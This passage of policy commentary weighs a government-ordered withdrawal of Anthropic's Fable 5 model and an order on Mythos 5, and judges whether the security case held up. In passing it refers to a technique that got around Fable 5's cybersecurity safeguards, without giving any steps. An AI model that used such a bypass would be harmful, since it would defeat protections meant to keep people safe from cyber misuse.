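Customers worldwide lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks. PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* called the move unprecedented, and other developers now have to plan for the possibility of another. The benefit is harder to estimate because the government hasn't published its tests. A short withdrawal would have been defensible, given how little anyone knew on June 12. The case for keeping Fable 5 offline weakened once Anthropic had shown that less capable models could produce the same results.

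If the government has unpublished evidence that the technique produced a large capability gain, even a long withdrawal of Fable 5 might have been justified. It is much harder to see how such evidence could justify the order on Mythos 5, because Mythos 5's vetted users already had the model without the cybersecurity safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave them nothing new. The government was also worried about whom Anthropic had admitted, but it could have dealt with that by removing the organisations it distrusted.
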